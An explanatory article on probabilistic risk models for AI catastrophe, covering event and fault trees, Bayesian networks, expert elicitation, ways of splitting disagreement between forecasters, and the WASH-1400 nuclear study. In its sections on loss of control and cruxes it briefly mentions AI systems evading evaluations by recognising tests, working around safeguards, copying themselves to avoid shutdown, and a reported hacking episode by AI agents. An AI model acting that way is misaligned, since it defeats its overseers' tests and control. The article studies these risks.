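# Using probabilistic risk models to structure disagreement about the risks of AI development

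## What is a probabilistic risk model?

A probabilistic risk model is an explicit account of how a source of danger leads to harm, with probabilities and sizes of harm attached to its steps. Engineers build such models for nuclear plants, chemical plants and spacecraft, and a small group of researchers now wants to do the same for advanced AI. Part of the attraction is that informed people give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and seldom find out why.

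Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In a later round, from December 2024, the lower quartile was 1% and the upper quartile 25%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Prominent individuals differ even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Two groups of forecasters brought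 together by researchers to debate the question had medians of 20% and 0.12%.

The numbers alone don't explain such a gap. The two sides may disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether safeguards will work, or what would happen if they failed. They may even be thinking of different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider existential catastrophe. These details can change an estimate greatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. The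 Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. His estimate specifies the event and the time frame, but the figure alone gives a reader who disagrees no assumptions to dispute.

### From hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm (the bad outcome). Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The division follows an older definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

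For example, suppose a criminal group uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to hospital staff, hoping someone will give up a password. The group plans to use the password to enter the network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The hazard is an AI system that can write such emails. The causal pathway runs from the emails to the stolen password, then to an undetected intrusion, and finally to locked records that the hospital cannot restore. The harm is a long outage. Its likelihood is the probability that a single attack causes such an outage, and its severity is the cost, say $20 million.

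### The attack as an event tree and a fault tree

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward into possible outcomes. Here the initiating event is the attack. Suppose that an employee gives up a password in 30% of attacks, that the security team then fails to notice the intruder 20% of the time, and that the backup fails 25% of the time. Each number of this kind is a parameter of the risk model. Multiplying along each branch gives four outcomes whose probabilities add up to one:

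| Outcome of one attack | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives up a password | 0.70 | $0 | $0 |
| The security team notices the intruder | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | $100,000 | $24,000 |
| Nobody notices, but the backup works | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.045 | $1 million | $45,000 |
| Nobody notices and the backup fails | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.015 | $20 million | $300,000 |

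The expected loss is $369,000 per attack, and about four-fifths of it comes from the least likely branch. This is common when harms can be very large, and is one reason analysts of catastrophic risk spend so much effort on small probabilities.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the unwanted outcome (the long outage) back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Logical gates join the failures. An AND gate requires every input, so the long outage occurs only if the intruder has a working password, nobody notices and the backup fails. An OR gate requires at least one input. Working backwards from the password, the analyst might see that the group could also buy one from an earlier data leak, and give that a 10% chance. If this route and the emails are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37. The chance of a long outage is then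 0.37 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1.85%, compared with 1.5% in the event tree, whose author had thought only of emails.

The smallest sets of failures that suffice to cause the outcome are called minimal cut sets. The example has two, one for each way of getting a password. Both include the failed backup, so repairing the backup blocks both. Analysts often use the two kinds of tree together, with an event tree for the sequence of an accident and a fault tree for each safety system that might fail along the way. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the two together.

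### Dependence between steps: Bayesian networks

Both trees so far took the backup to fail a quarter of the time, whatever else had gone wrong. That is doubtful. A hospital that skimps on security probably has inattentive monitoring and bad backups at once. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a graph of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities conditional on the variables that feed into it. Let the funding of the security team feed into both defences, and let half of all hospitals fund theirs well:

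| Security team | Chance that nobody notices the intruder | Chance that the backup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 5% | 5% |
| Underfunded | 35% | 45% |

The average failure rates are still 20% and 25%, but the chance that both defences fail is now (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.45) = 0.08, up from the 0.05 given by multiplying the averages. With the 37% chance of a working password, the probability of a long outage rises from 1.85% to 2.96%. This increase comes entirely from the arrows, since nobody has changed their opinion about how often either defence fails.

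A network also lets an analyst reason from evidence back to causes. If an inspector finds that the backup has failed, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the team is underfunded is (0.5 × 0.45) / 0.25 = 90%, and the probability that an intruder would go unnoticed rises from 20% to 32%.

This flexibility can require large tables. A yes-or-no variable needs a table of four rows if it has two yes-or-no inputs and 1,024 rows if it has ten, and somebody has to supply every number. Jackson and colleagues list this exponential growth among the method's limits. They add that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

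### Ranges in place of single numbers: Monte Carlo simulation

An analyst who is unsure of the true values might estimate that employees give up a password in 10% to 50% of attacks, rather than exactly 30%, and put the chance that both defences fail between 2% and 14%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain parameter, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 42% and 5%, which gives a 2.4% chance of a long outage; the next might be 18% and 11%, which gives 2.9%. If every value within each range is equally likely and the draws are independent, 90% of the results lie between about 0.9% and 6%, with a median of 2.7%.

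The output is a distribution, and its accuracy depends on the ranges that went in. An analyst who had never thought of leaked passwords would get a precise-looking distribution around the wrong answer. Touzet and colleagues warn more generally that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

### Chance, ignorance and events without precedent

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. Even if everyone knew that the probability of a long outage was exactly 3%, they could not say whether the next attack would cause one, just as someone who knows that a die is fair cannot say how it will land. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and more study does not remove it. The range from 0.9% to 6% reflects ignorance of the true rate, which analysts call epistemic uncertainty. Research can reduce this ignorance by providing better data, but chance calls for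 insurance and spare capacity. A common summary of risk is a risk curve, which plots the probability that damage will reach at least a given size. A single curve blends the two kinds of uncertainty, so for high-stakes AI decisions Touzet and colleagues favour a family of curves, spaced further apart where the experts or the data disagree more.

They see the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. There is little history to go on, outsiders lack access to the systems, and even developers have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour, because they train the systems by optimisation on data without designing the parts.

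When someone gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe that has never happened, the number expresses a degree of belief. The person considers the event as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The number cannot be a frequency, because there is no set of comparable worlds in which to count catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that extinction can occur despite a low estimate, and survival despite a high one, so a single outcome will not settle who judged well. Others can still check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, whether they change sensibly in response to evidence, and whether, across many resolved questions, the things she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

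Some people think such numbers are too poorly grounded to be worth stating. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, on the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but he also thought 10% was not unreasonable. Agreement on a figure would not make it better grounded. Kauk put the researchers' survey question to 241 large language models and got answers clustered tightly around 10%, but he thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts.

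A risk model still relies on judgement, but only for the steps that lack data. Although the hospital has never had the outage, it can test its backups and send its own staff fake emails to see how many respond. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that for novel or very rare events, assessors should choose between coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of attempting exact probabilities.

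### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. AI risk modelers need it because other sources supply too few of the numbers. Jackson and colleagues observe that incident databases often record an attack without recording what an AI system contributed to it. As attackers start using AI routinely, it also becomes harder to find out how they would have fared without it.

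The procedure has to be formal because casual answers change with the wording of the question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. Answers also depend on who responds, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Experts, like everyone else, also tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind, such as a recent failure that made headlines.

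Facilitators counter these biases by recruiting varied panels, training experts to state probabilities, and fixing the questions in advance. Many use a Delphi process, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round example with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. These experts rated each risk as a whole. To fill in a risk model, a facilitator instead asks about one step at a time, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

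Estimates elicited from experts are still opinions, not measurements. Elicitation is also slow and expensive, and Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no prior data to calibrate on, even though that lack of data is why people consult them.

### Misuse, loss of control and the limits of capability tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Work on risk models for catastrophe concentrates on misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction, means AI systems acting outside anyone's effective control.

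Misuse is easier to model than loss of control. Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, so an analyst can start from their earlier success rate and estimate how much AI adds to it, which is usually called uplift. Catastrophic loss of control has no such baseline, and an AI system that works around its safeguards may find a path that no one included in the tree. Smaller precedents have begun to appear. According to the Los Angeles Times, some 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. Analysts still have to judge how much such an episode should change an estimate of the risk to humanity as a whole.

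AI developers routinely measure what their systems can do, for example how many hacking exercises a system completes, and publish the results. Touzet and colleagues insist that such scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output, which holds for both families. In the hospital example, suppose that the group's emails would obtain a password in 10% of attacks without AI, and that the AI system triples this to 30%. The probability of a long outage then rises from 1.52% to 2.96%, which is less than double, because some intruders would have bought a password anyway. The probability also depends on the target. With the same AI system, and so the same test score, it is about 0.09% for a hospital with a well-funded security team and about 5.8% for an underfunded one, more than sixty times as high.

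Test scores can also misrepresent a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release. An analyst who uses a test result in a risk model therefore needs to put a range around it and justify the range's width.

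## How does a model show where two people disagree?

A hospital's director and its insurer can study the same AI system and test results and still give very different probabilities of a long outage. They might disagree about what counts as the harm, which steps lead to it, what numbers to assign to those steps, or how to value the outcomes.

Suppose the director counts an outage as long after a week and the insurer after a day. They are then estimating the probability of different harms, so their numbers should differ even if they agree about everything else. The choice of definition can also change how far apart two groups appear. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on two groups of forecasters whose median probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. That question covered only human extinction and a collapse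 lasting at least a million years. When the question also covered the loss of half the population and very low human well-being before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, and the ratio between them fell from more than 160 to less than five.

The director and the insurer may also have different causal steps in mind. If only the insurer has thought of passwords leaked in earlier breaches, their trees differ, and comparing their figures for deceptive emails will not reveal this. Or they may list the same steps but disagree about an arrow between them, such as the one from the security budget to both defences, which raised the chance that both fail from 5% to 8%. If they agree on the steps and arrows, they can still put different numbers on them. Even if they agree on the numbers, the director may regard a week of cancelled operations as far worse than a $20 million loss, while the insurer considers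 only the money.

A shared model shows differences in numbers most clearly, because both people estimate the same quantities. It can show a difference about the harm if each person writes down the outcome they mean, so that the tree includes both a day's outage and a week's outage as separate outcomes. It can show a difference about the steps leading to harm only if it includes both people's pathways. The probabilities don't include values, but the model can help isolate disagreements about them. If two people accept the same probability for every outcome and still disagree about whether to buy better backups, they must differ in how they value the outcomes or in how much risk they will bear. People who disagree about the probabilities can also support the same policy. One of the sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues questioned thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for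 the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Splitting a hundredfold gap

Differences in numbers are the easiest to analyse. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on a four-step path to an AI catastrophe, and each estimates the probability of every step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying their estimates puts the probability of a catastrophe by this path at 10% for Ann and 0.1% for Ben.

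| Step | Ann | Ben | Ann ÷ Ben | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a highly capable AI system | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| The system pursues goals that its developers did not intend | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 35% |
| The developers deploy it anyway | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 15% |
| Nobody stops it before a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 50% |
| All four steps | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The four ratios multiply to 100, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 100. In base 10, the sum is 0 + 0.699 + 0.301 + 1 = 2, and dividing each term by 2 gives the shares. The split is exact, though the table rounds it to whole percentages, and it doesn't depend on the base or the order of the steps.

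Ann and Ben now know that they agree about whether someone will build such a system, and that half of their disagreement is about whether people could stop it. They could not have learned this from the differences in percentage points, which are 40 points for unintended goals and 45 for the failure to stop the system. Differences in points are especially misleading when probabilities are small. If Ben had given the last step 0.5% instead of 5%, the difference on that step would have grown by only 4.5 points, but the overall gap would have grown from a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

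This assumes that both of them conditioned each answer on the earlier steps. Suppose Ben gave the last step a low probability because he was still picturing a system with harmless goals. He would then have counted the same doubt twice, and part of the disagreement would show up at the wrong step.

### Why the order matters for absolute differences

One can also divide up the absolute gap of 9.9 percentage points by replacing Ann's numbers with Ben's one at a time and recording how far the result falls, but the size of each fall depends on the order of replacement. Replacing the number for unintended goals first lowers the result by 8 points, from 10% to 2%, while replacing it last lowers the result by only 0.4 points, from 0.5% to 0.1%. Ben's number cuts the result by four-fifths in both cases, but the last replacement starts from a much smaller result.

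| Step | Fall if swapped from first step to last | Fall if swapped from last step to first | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | 8.0 points | 0.4 points | 3.60 points |
| Deployment | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 1.95 points |
| Failure to stop the system | 0.9 points | 9.0 points | 4.35 points |
| Total | 9.9 points | 9.9 points | 9.90 points |

The averages in the last column are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount that their arrival adds, across every order in which the members could join. Here the members are the three steps that differ, which can be ordered in six ways. The averages always add up to the whole gap. In this example they are 36%, 20% and 44% of it, fairly close to the logarithmic shares.

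For a simple chain, the logarithmic split is easier and needs no averaging, but Shapley values are more useful when a model contains alternatives. In the hospital example, an intruder can get a password through emails or buy a leaked one. Suppose the director gives these routes 60% and 50%, the insurer gives each of them 10%, and both treat the routes as independent. The chance that at least one route works is then 80% for the director and 19% for the insurer. Replacing the director's figure for emails with the insurer's first lowers the result from 80% to 55%, or 25 points. If the figure for leaked passwords has already been replaced, the same change lowers the result from 64% to 19%, or 45 points. The second drop is larger because making one route less likely to work matters more when the other is also unlikely to work.

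Taking logarithms of these results doesn't remove the dependence on order, because the result is no longer just the product of the two probabilities. The Shapley values are 35 points for emails and 26 for leaked passwords, which add up to the gap of 61. The method also works for larger models. Ten disputed parameters can be swapped in about 3.6 million orders, but a computer needs to run the model only 1,024 times, once for each combination of the two people's numbers.

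A Shapley value is a convention for dividing up a joint effect. Fixing the hospital's email would not necessarily remove 35 points of risk, because the reduction also depends on what the hospital does about leaked passwords. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at a workshop on AI risk models also saw promise in using Shapley values to check whether the variables keep the same order of importance when different people supply the inputs. If they do, the model is at least internally coherent, although it may still misrepresent the world.

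### Sensitivity analysis

The methods so far compare two sets of numbers, but sensitivity analysis needs only one person's estimates. The analyst varies a parameter across its plausible range, holds the others fixed, and records how much the result changes.

Halving any one number in Ann's chain halves the result, so how much each step could change the result depends on how wide a range she would allow for it. Suppose she would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.6 for unintended goals and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for the failure to stop the system. The first range moves her result between 8% and 12%, the second between 2% and 18%. Most of her uncertainty is therefore about whether people could stop the system, and a good argument from Ben might change her estimate for that step a lot. His 0.1 for unintended goals is far outside her range, so the two probably rely on different evidence or understand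 the step differently. It would make sense for them to find out which before they argue about the number.

People can also use sensitivity analysis to find which parameters they may ignore. As Jackson and colleagues point out, if the result hardly changes when a parameter varies widely, an error in that parameter matters less. They also warn that when data are scarce, small changes in assumptions can produce large differences in the result. In that case, Ann and Ben would do better to compare ranges than single figures.

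Varying one parameter at a time can lead an analyst to underestimate how much parameters matter together, though. In the password example, replacing only the director's figure for emails lowers the result by 25 points, and replacing only the figure for leaked passwords lowers it by 16. Replacing both lowers it by 61, which is 20 points more than the sum. Checking pairs of parameters helps, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten parameters already form 45.

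### Value of information

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result would change if a parameter had a different value, but not how likely anyone is to learn the parameter's true value. To address this, people who study disagreement look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main question. Rosenberg and colleagues score each candidate crux by its value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects the answer to change her own belief.

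Call the main event U, here an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and call the crux event C. The person states three probabilities: that U happens, that C happens, and that U happens given C. The fourth, the probability of U if C does not happen, follows from these:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her 20% to 28%. These three answers imply that she should drop to 15.7% if no such behaviour appears, because (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157. If this calculation gives a negative number for someone, their three answers contradict each other.

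The next step is to measure the size of a change in belief. Rosenberg and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability lies from another. For a new belief p and an old belief q it is

D(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

It is easiest to understand through the log score, a way of grading forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. D(p‖q) is the improvement in score that a person expects from using p in place of q, if p is the right probability. VOI averages this improvement over the two possible answers to the crux:

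VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C)‖P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, the move from 20% to 28% has a value of 0.0080 and the move from 20% to 15.7% has a value of 0.0027. The VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The most informative question for her is whether the catastrophe will happen, because the answer would move her probability to 100% or 0%. Its VOI is −(0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.8 × log 0.8) = 0.217. The crux's VOI is 2.08% of that maximum, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider relatively high for a question that will have an answer by 2030.

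The measure of value of information (VOI) is logarithmic because many forecasters work with very low probabilities, where a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can mean more than a change from 15% to 18%. Even on this scale, people who are nearly certain have a low VOI. The maximum is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, so a fair comparison should include each person's VOI as a percentage of their maximum as well as the raw figure. The second person's VOI has to be low because her present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. At 0.1%, she cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely that she will end up above 1%.

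VOI measures changes in belief, so it doesn't show whether an event would itself raise or lower the risk. Each step in Ann and Ben's chain is part of the path to catastrophe, but a crux may only be a sign of how likely catastrophe is. For example, someone might become more worried if the US government passed strict AI rules, even if she believes the rules reduce the risk, because she thinks Congress would pass them only after something frightening had happened.

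### Value of discrimination

An answer that changes one person's mind need not bring two people closer together. For pairs, Rosenberg and colleagues use the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares the gap between two people today with the gap they can expect once the crux has an answer. They measure the gap by applying the same divergence in both directions. If one person's belief is a and the other's is b, then

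Gap(a, b) = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a)

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. It is the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product), converted back into a probability.

In the report's example, Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. The crux of their disagreement is whether AI will cause transformative economic growth by 2030.

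| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1% | 40% |
| Transformative growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Extinction if the growth happens | 90% | 90% |
| Extinction if it does not | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |

The gap between Alice and Bob is 0.71 today. It would fall to zero if the growth happened and to about 0.005 if it did not. The compromise probability of growth is about 8%, and the VOD is 99.3% of its theoretical maximum. Alice and Bob agree almost completely about what the growth would mean, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how likely the growth is.

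A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux. Alice and Bob each expect the other to move close to their own estimate, not to a compromise somewhere between 1% and 40%. By Alice's probabilities, Bob will end up at 1.6% on average, while by Bob's, Alice will end up at an average of 39.7%.

The compromise weight hides this, since neither Alice nor Bob believes that the chance of growth is 8%. An alternative is to calculate what Alice would learn if Bob were right about the crux. Her VOI is about 0.02 with her own 1% chance of growth and about 0.73 with his 44%, nearly forty times as much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the study, has been exploring such measures, which it calls "counterpart credences". A large difference between the two figures may also give Alice and Bob a good reason to bet.

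The answers to some questions push people further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues found that some forecasters would take explosive economic growth as evidence that people can control powerful AI, while others would take it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Suppose two people both give such growth a 50% chance. One puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and would raise it to 30% if the growth happened and lower it to 10% if it did not. The other puts it at 2%, and would lower it to 1% if the growth happened and raise it to 3% if it did not. Their gap is 0.20 now and would average about 0.26 afterwards, so the VOD is about −0.06. A question with a negative VOD is called a divergent crux. It can still be worth asking, because it exposes a disagreement about what the evidence means.

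This verdict depends on the choice of scale. In percentage points, the same two people are 18 apart today and would be either 29 or 7 apart once the crux is resolved, which again averages 18. When two people give a crux the same probability, and the same person has the higher estimate whatever the answer, resolving the crux cannot change the average gap in percentage points. On that scale, the most promising questions for reaching agreement are those like the one about growth by 2030, where Alice and Bob disagree about what will happen but agree about what it would mean.

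### The largest difference is not always the best place to look

Two groups can disagree widely about a parameter that has little effect on their views of the overall risk. One question in the study was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030. The median forecast was 80% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics, a wider gap than on any other candidate crux. Yet the median VOI was zero in both groups, because learning the answer would not have changed most of these people's views on catastrophe.

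Even a parameter that matters may be a poor target for research. Half of Ann and Ben's disagreement is about whether people could stop a dangerous system after it was deployed, and it is hard to see what safe experiment would settle that. Disagreement about whether AI systems develop unintended goals accounts for only 35% of the gap, but researchers can look for such goals in current systems. A study that resolved half of this smaller dispute would help more than one that made no progress on the larger one.

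Sometimes resolving a disagreement wouldn't change what anyone does. Decision analysts define the "value of information" as how much the information is expected to improve a choice, so information can have no value even when it changes beliefs. If a regulator requires a safeguard whenever the risk exceeds 0.01%, Ann's and Ben's estimates are both far above that threshold, and the regulator can act before they agree.

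A single question is also unlikely to close a very large gap. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that if such a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The example of Alice and Bob shows that such a question can exist, but it requires them to disagree even more sharply about economic growth by 2030 than about extinction by 2100, even though people usually have better evidence about the near future.

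### When people reject each other's structure

In the examples so far, both people accept the same steps, or at least the same crux. Many disputes about AI lack this common ground. The sceptics in the study tended to argue that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One worried participant took the opposite approach, called "default-failure", in which several things must go right for humanity to survive, so survival is the outcome that needs explaining.

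The two structures can give opposite results from identical numbers. Suppose each side lists four independent conditions and gives each a probability of 50%. If catastrophe requires all four of the sceptic's conditions, its probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If survival requires all four of the other side's conditions, survival has a probability of about 6% and catastrophe about 94%. A fault tree for catastrophe would have an AND gate in the first case and an OR gate in the second. Comparing the two sides' numbers step by step would not show this difference, because every number is 50%.

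The two people could put both structures into one larger model and estimate how likely each is to be right. Someone who gives the AND structure 90% and the OR structure 10% arrives at a 15% chance of catastrophe, and someone with the opposite weights arrives at 85%. This reduces their disagreement to one number, but it is not clear what evidence would settle that number, and a person who thinks the other structure is confused will give it no weight. It would be more useful to ask whether each condition is necessary. The sceptic might admit that a catastrophe could happen without one of her four steps, or her opponent might admit that humanity could survive without meeting one of the conditions he listed.

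If even that fails, each side can keep its own model. Jackson and colleagues note that results from models with different structures are hard to compare, but that differences between them can help identify which structural assumptions matter most. Two models may also produce different estimates of the total risk but the same ranking of safeguards, which could be enough to decide what to fund first.

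VOI and VOD also avoid the problem because they don't require two people to agree about steps, only about the wording of the main question and the crux. However, the two people learn which answers would change their minds without learning why. Even agreed wording can mislead. If they are asked how they would react to an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures an incident that meets the definition only on a technicality. Their answers would then differ even if both would react the same way to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues think better definitions can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

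## What did nuclear safety learn from modelling disputed risks?

Nuclear regulators faced these problems in the 1970s, when they tried to calculate the probability of an accident that had never happened at a commercial plant in the US. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed about the answer, and so did the experts the government asked to check it.

For years the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could estimate how bad an accident might be but not how likely it was. Its report on the worst case, WASH-740 (1957), described alarming consequences but did not calculate their probability. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that some experts refused to give a figure because doing so would encourage the belief that anyone could. For an update in 1965, a contractor put the probability of a catastrophic accident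 between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The commission attributed the large error in the estimate to common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several components at once, as when a crew makes the same maintenance error on two pumps. It did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study.

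Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new work from 1972. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. By the time he finished, Congress had abolished the commission and given its regulatory duties to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

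### What Rasmussen's team modelled

The team wanted to estimate the probability that a reactor's core would melt, because only melting fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity. They could not get this probability from operating experience alone. US commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, but there would be a 5% chance of that even if the yearly probability of a melt were 1 in 67 per reactor.

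The analysts therefore built event trees that started from a leak in the cooling system, or from a "transient", an event such as a power cut that forces the reactor to shut down. The branches showed whether each safety system worked or failed. The analysts used fault trees to estimate each system's chance of failure from failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of errors by operators and maintenance workers. They then estimated the harm from 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. They analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 that the US expected to have by about 1980.

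| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

By these figures, only about one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people within a year or so. The team thought its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five, and its death tolls by a factor of four.

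In the model, core melts looked more likely than the industry had assumed, but most looked far less harmful than its opponents feared. The model also changed the engineers' priorities. They had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but in the model more of the risk came from small leaks, transients and human error. For one of the two reactors, a problem with a check valve contributed most to the probability of a core melt, and the affected plants dealt with it within three years.

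Most readers saw only the executive summary, which focused on reassuring comparisons. According to the NRC summary, an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in a US population centre. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the old commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are exact, while the reactor figures were very uncertain.

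### The Lewis review

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics of the report, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could check them.

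Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticised how Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a boiling-water reactor, would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects every rod, it is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. The team had no data to justify choosing either mean, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

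They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had made from operating experience. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system inoperable. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 0.0015 per year. If operators test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system is out of order when needed is then 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is four to five times the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study. The calculation rests on a single failure, but a critic can see where every number came from.

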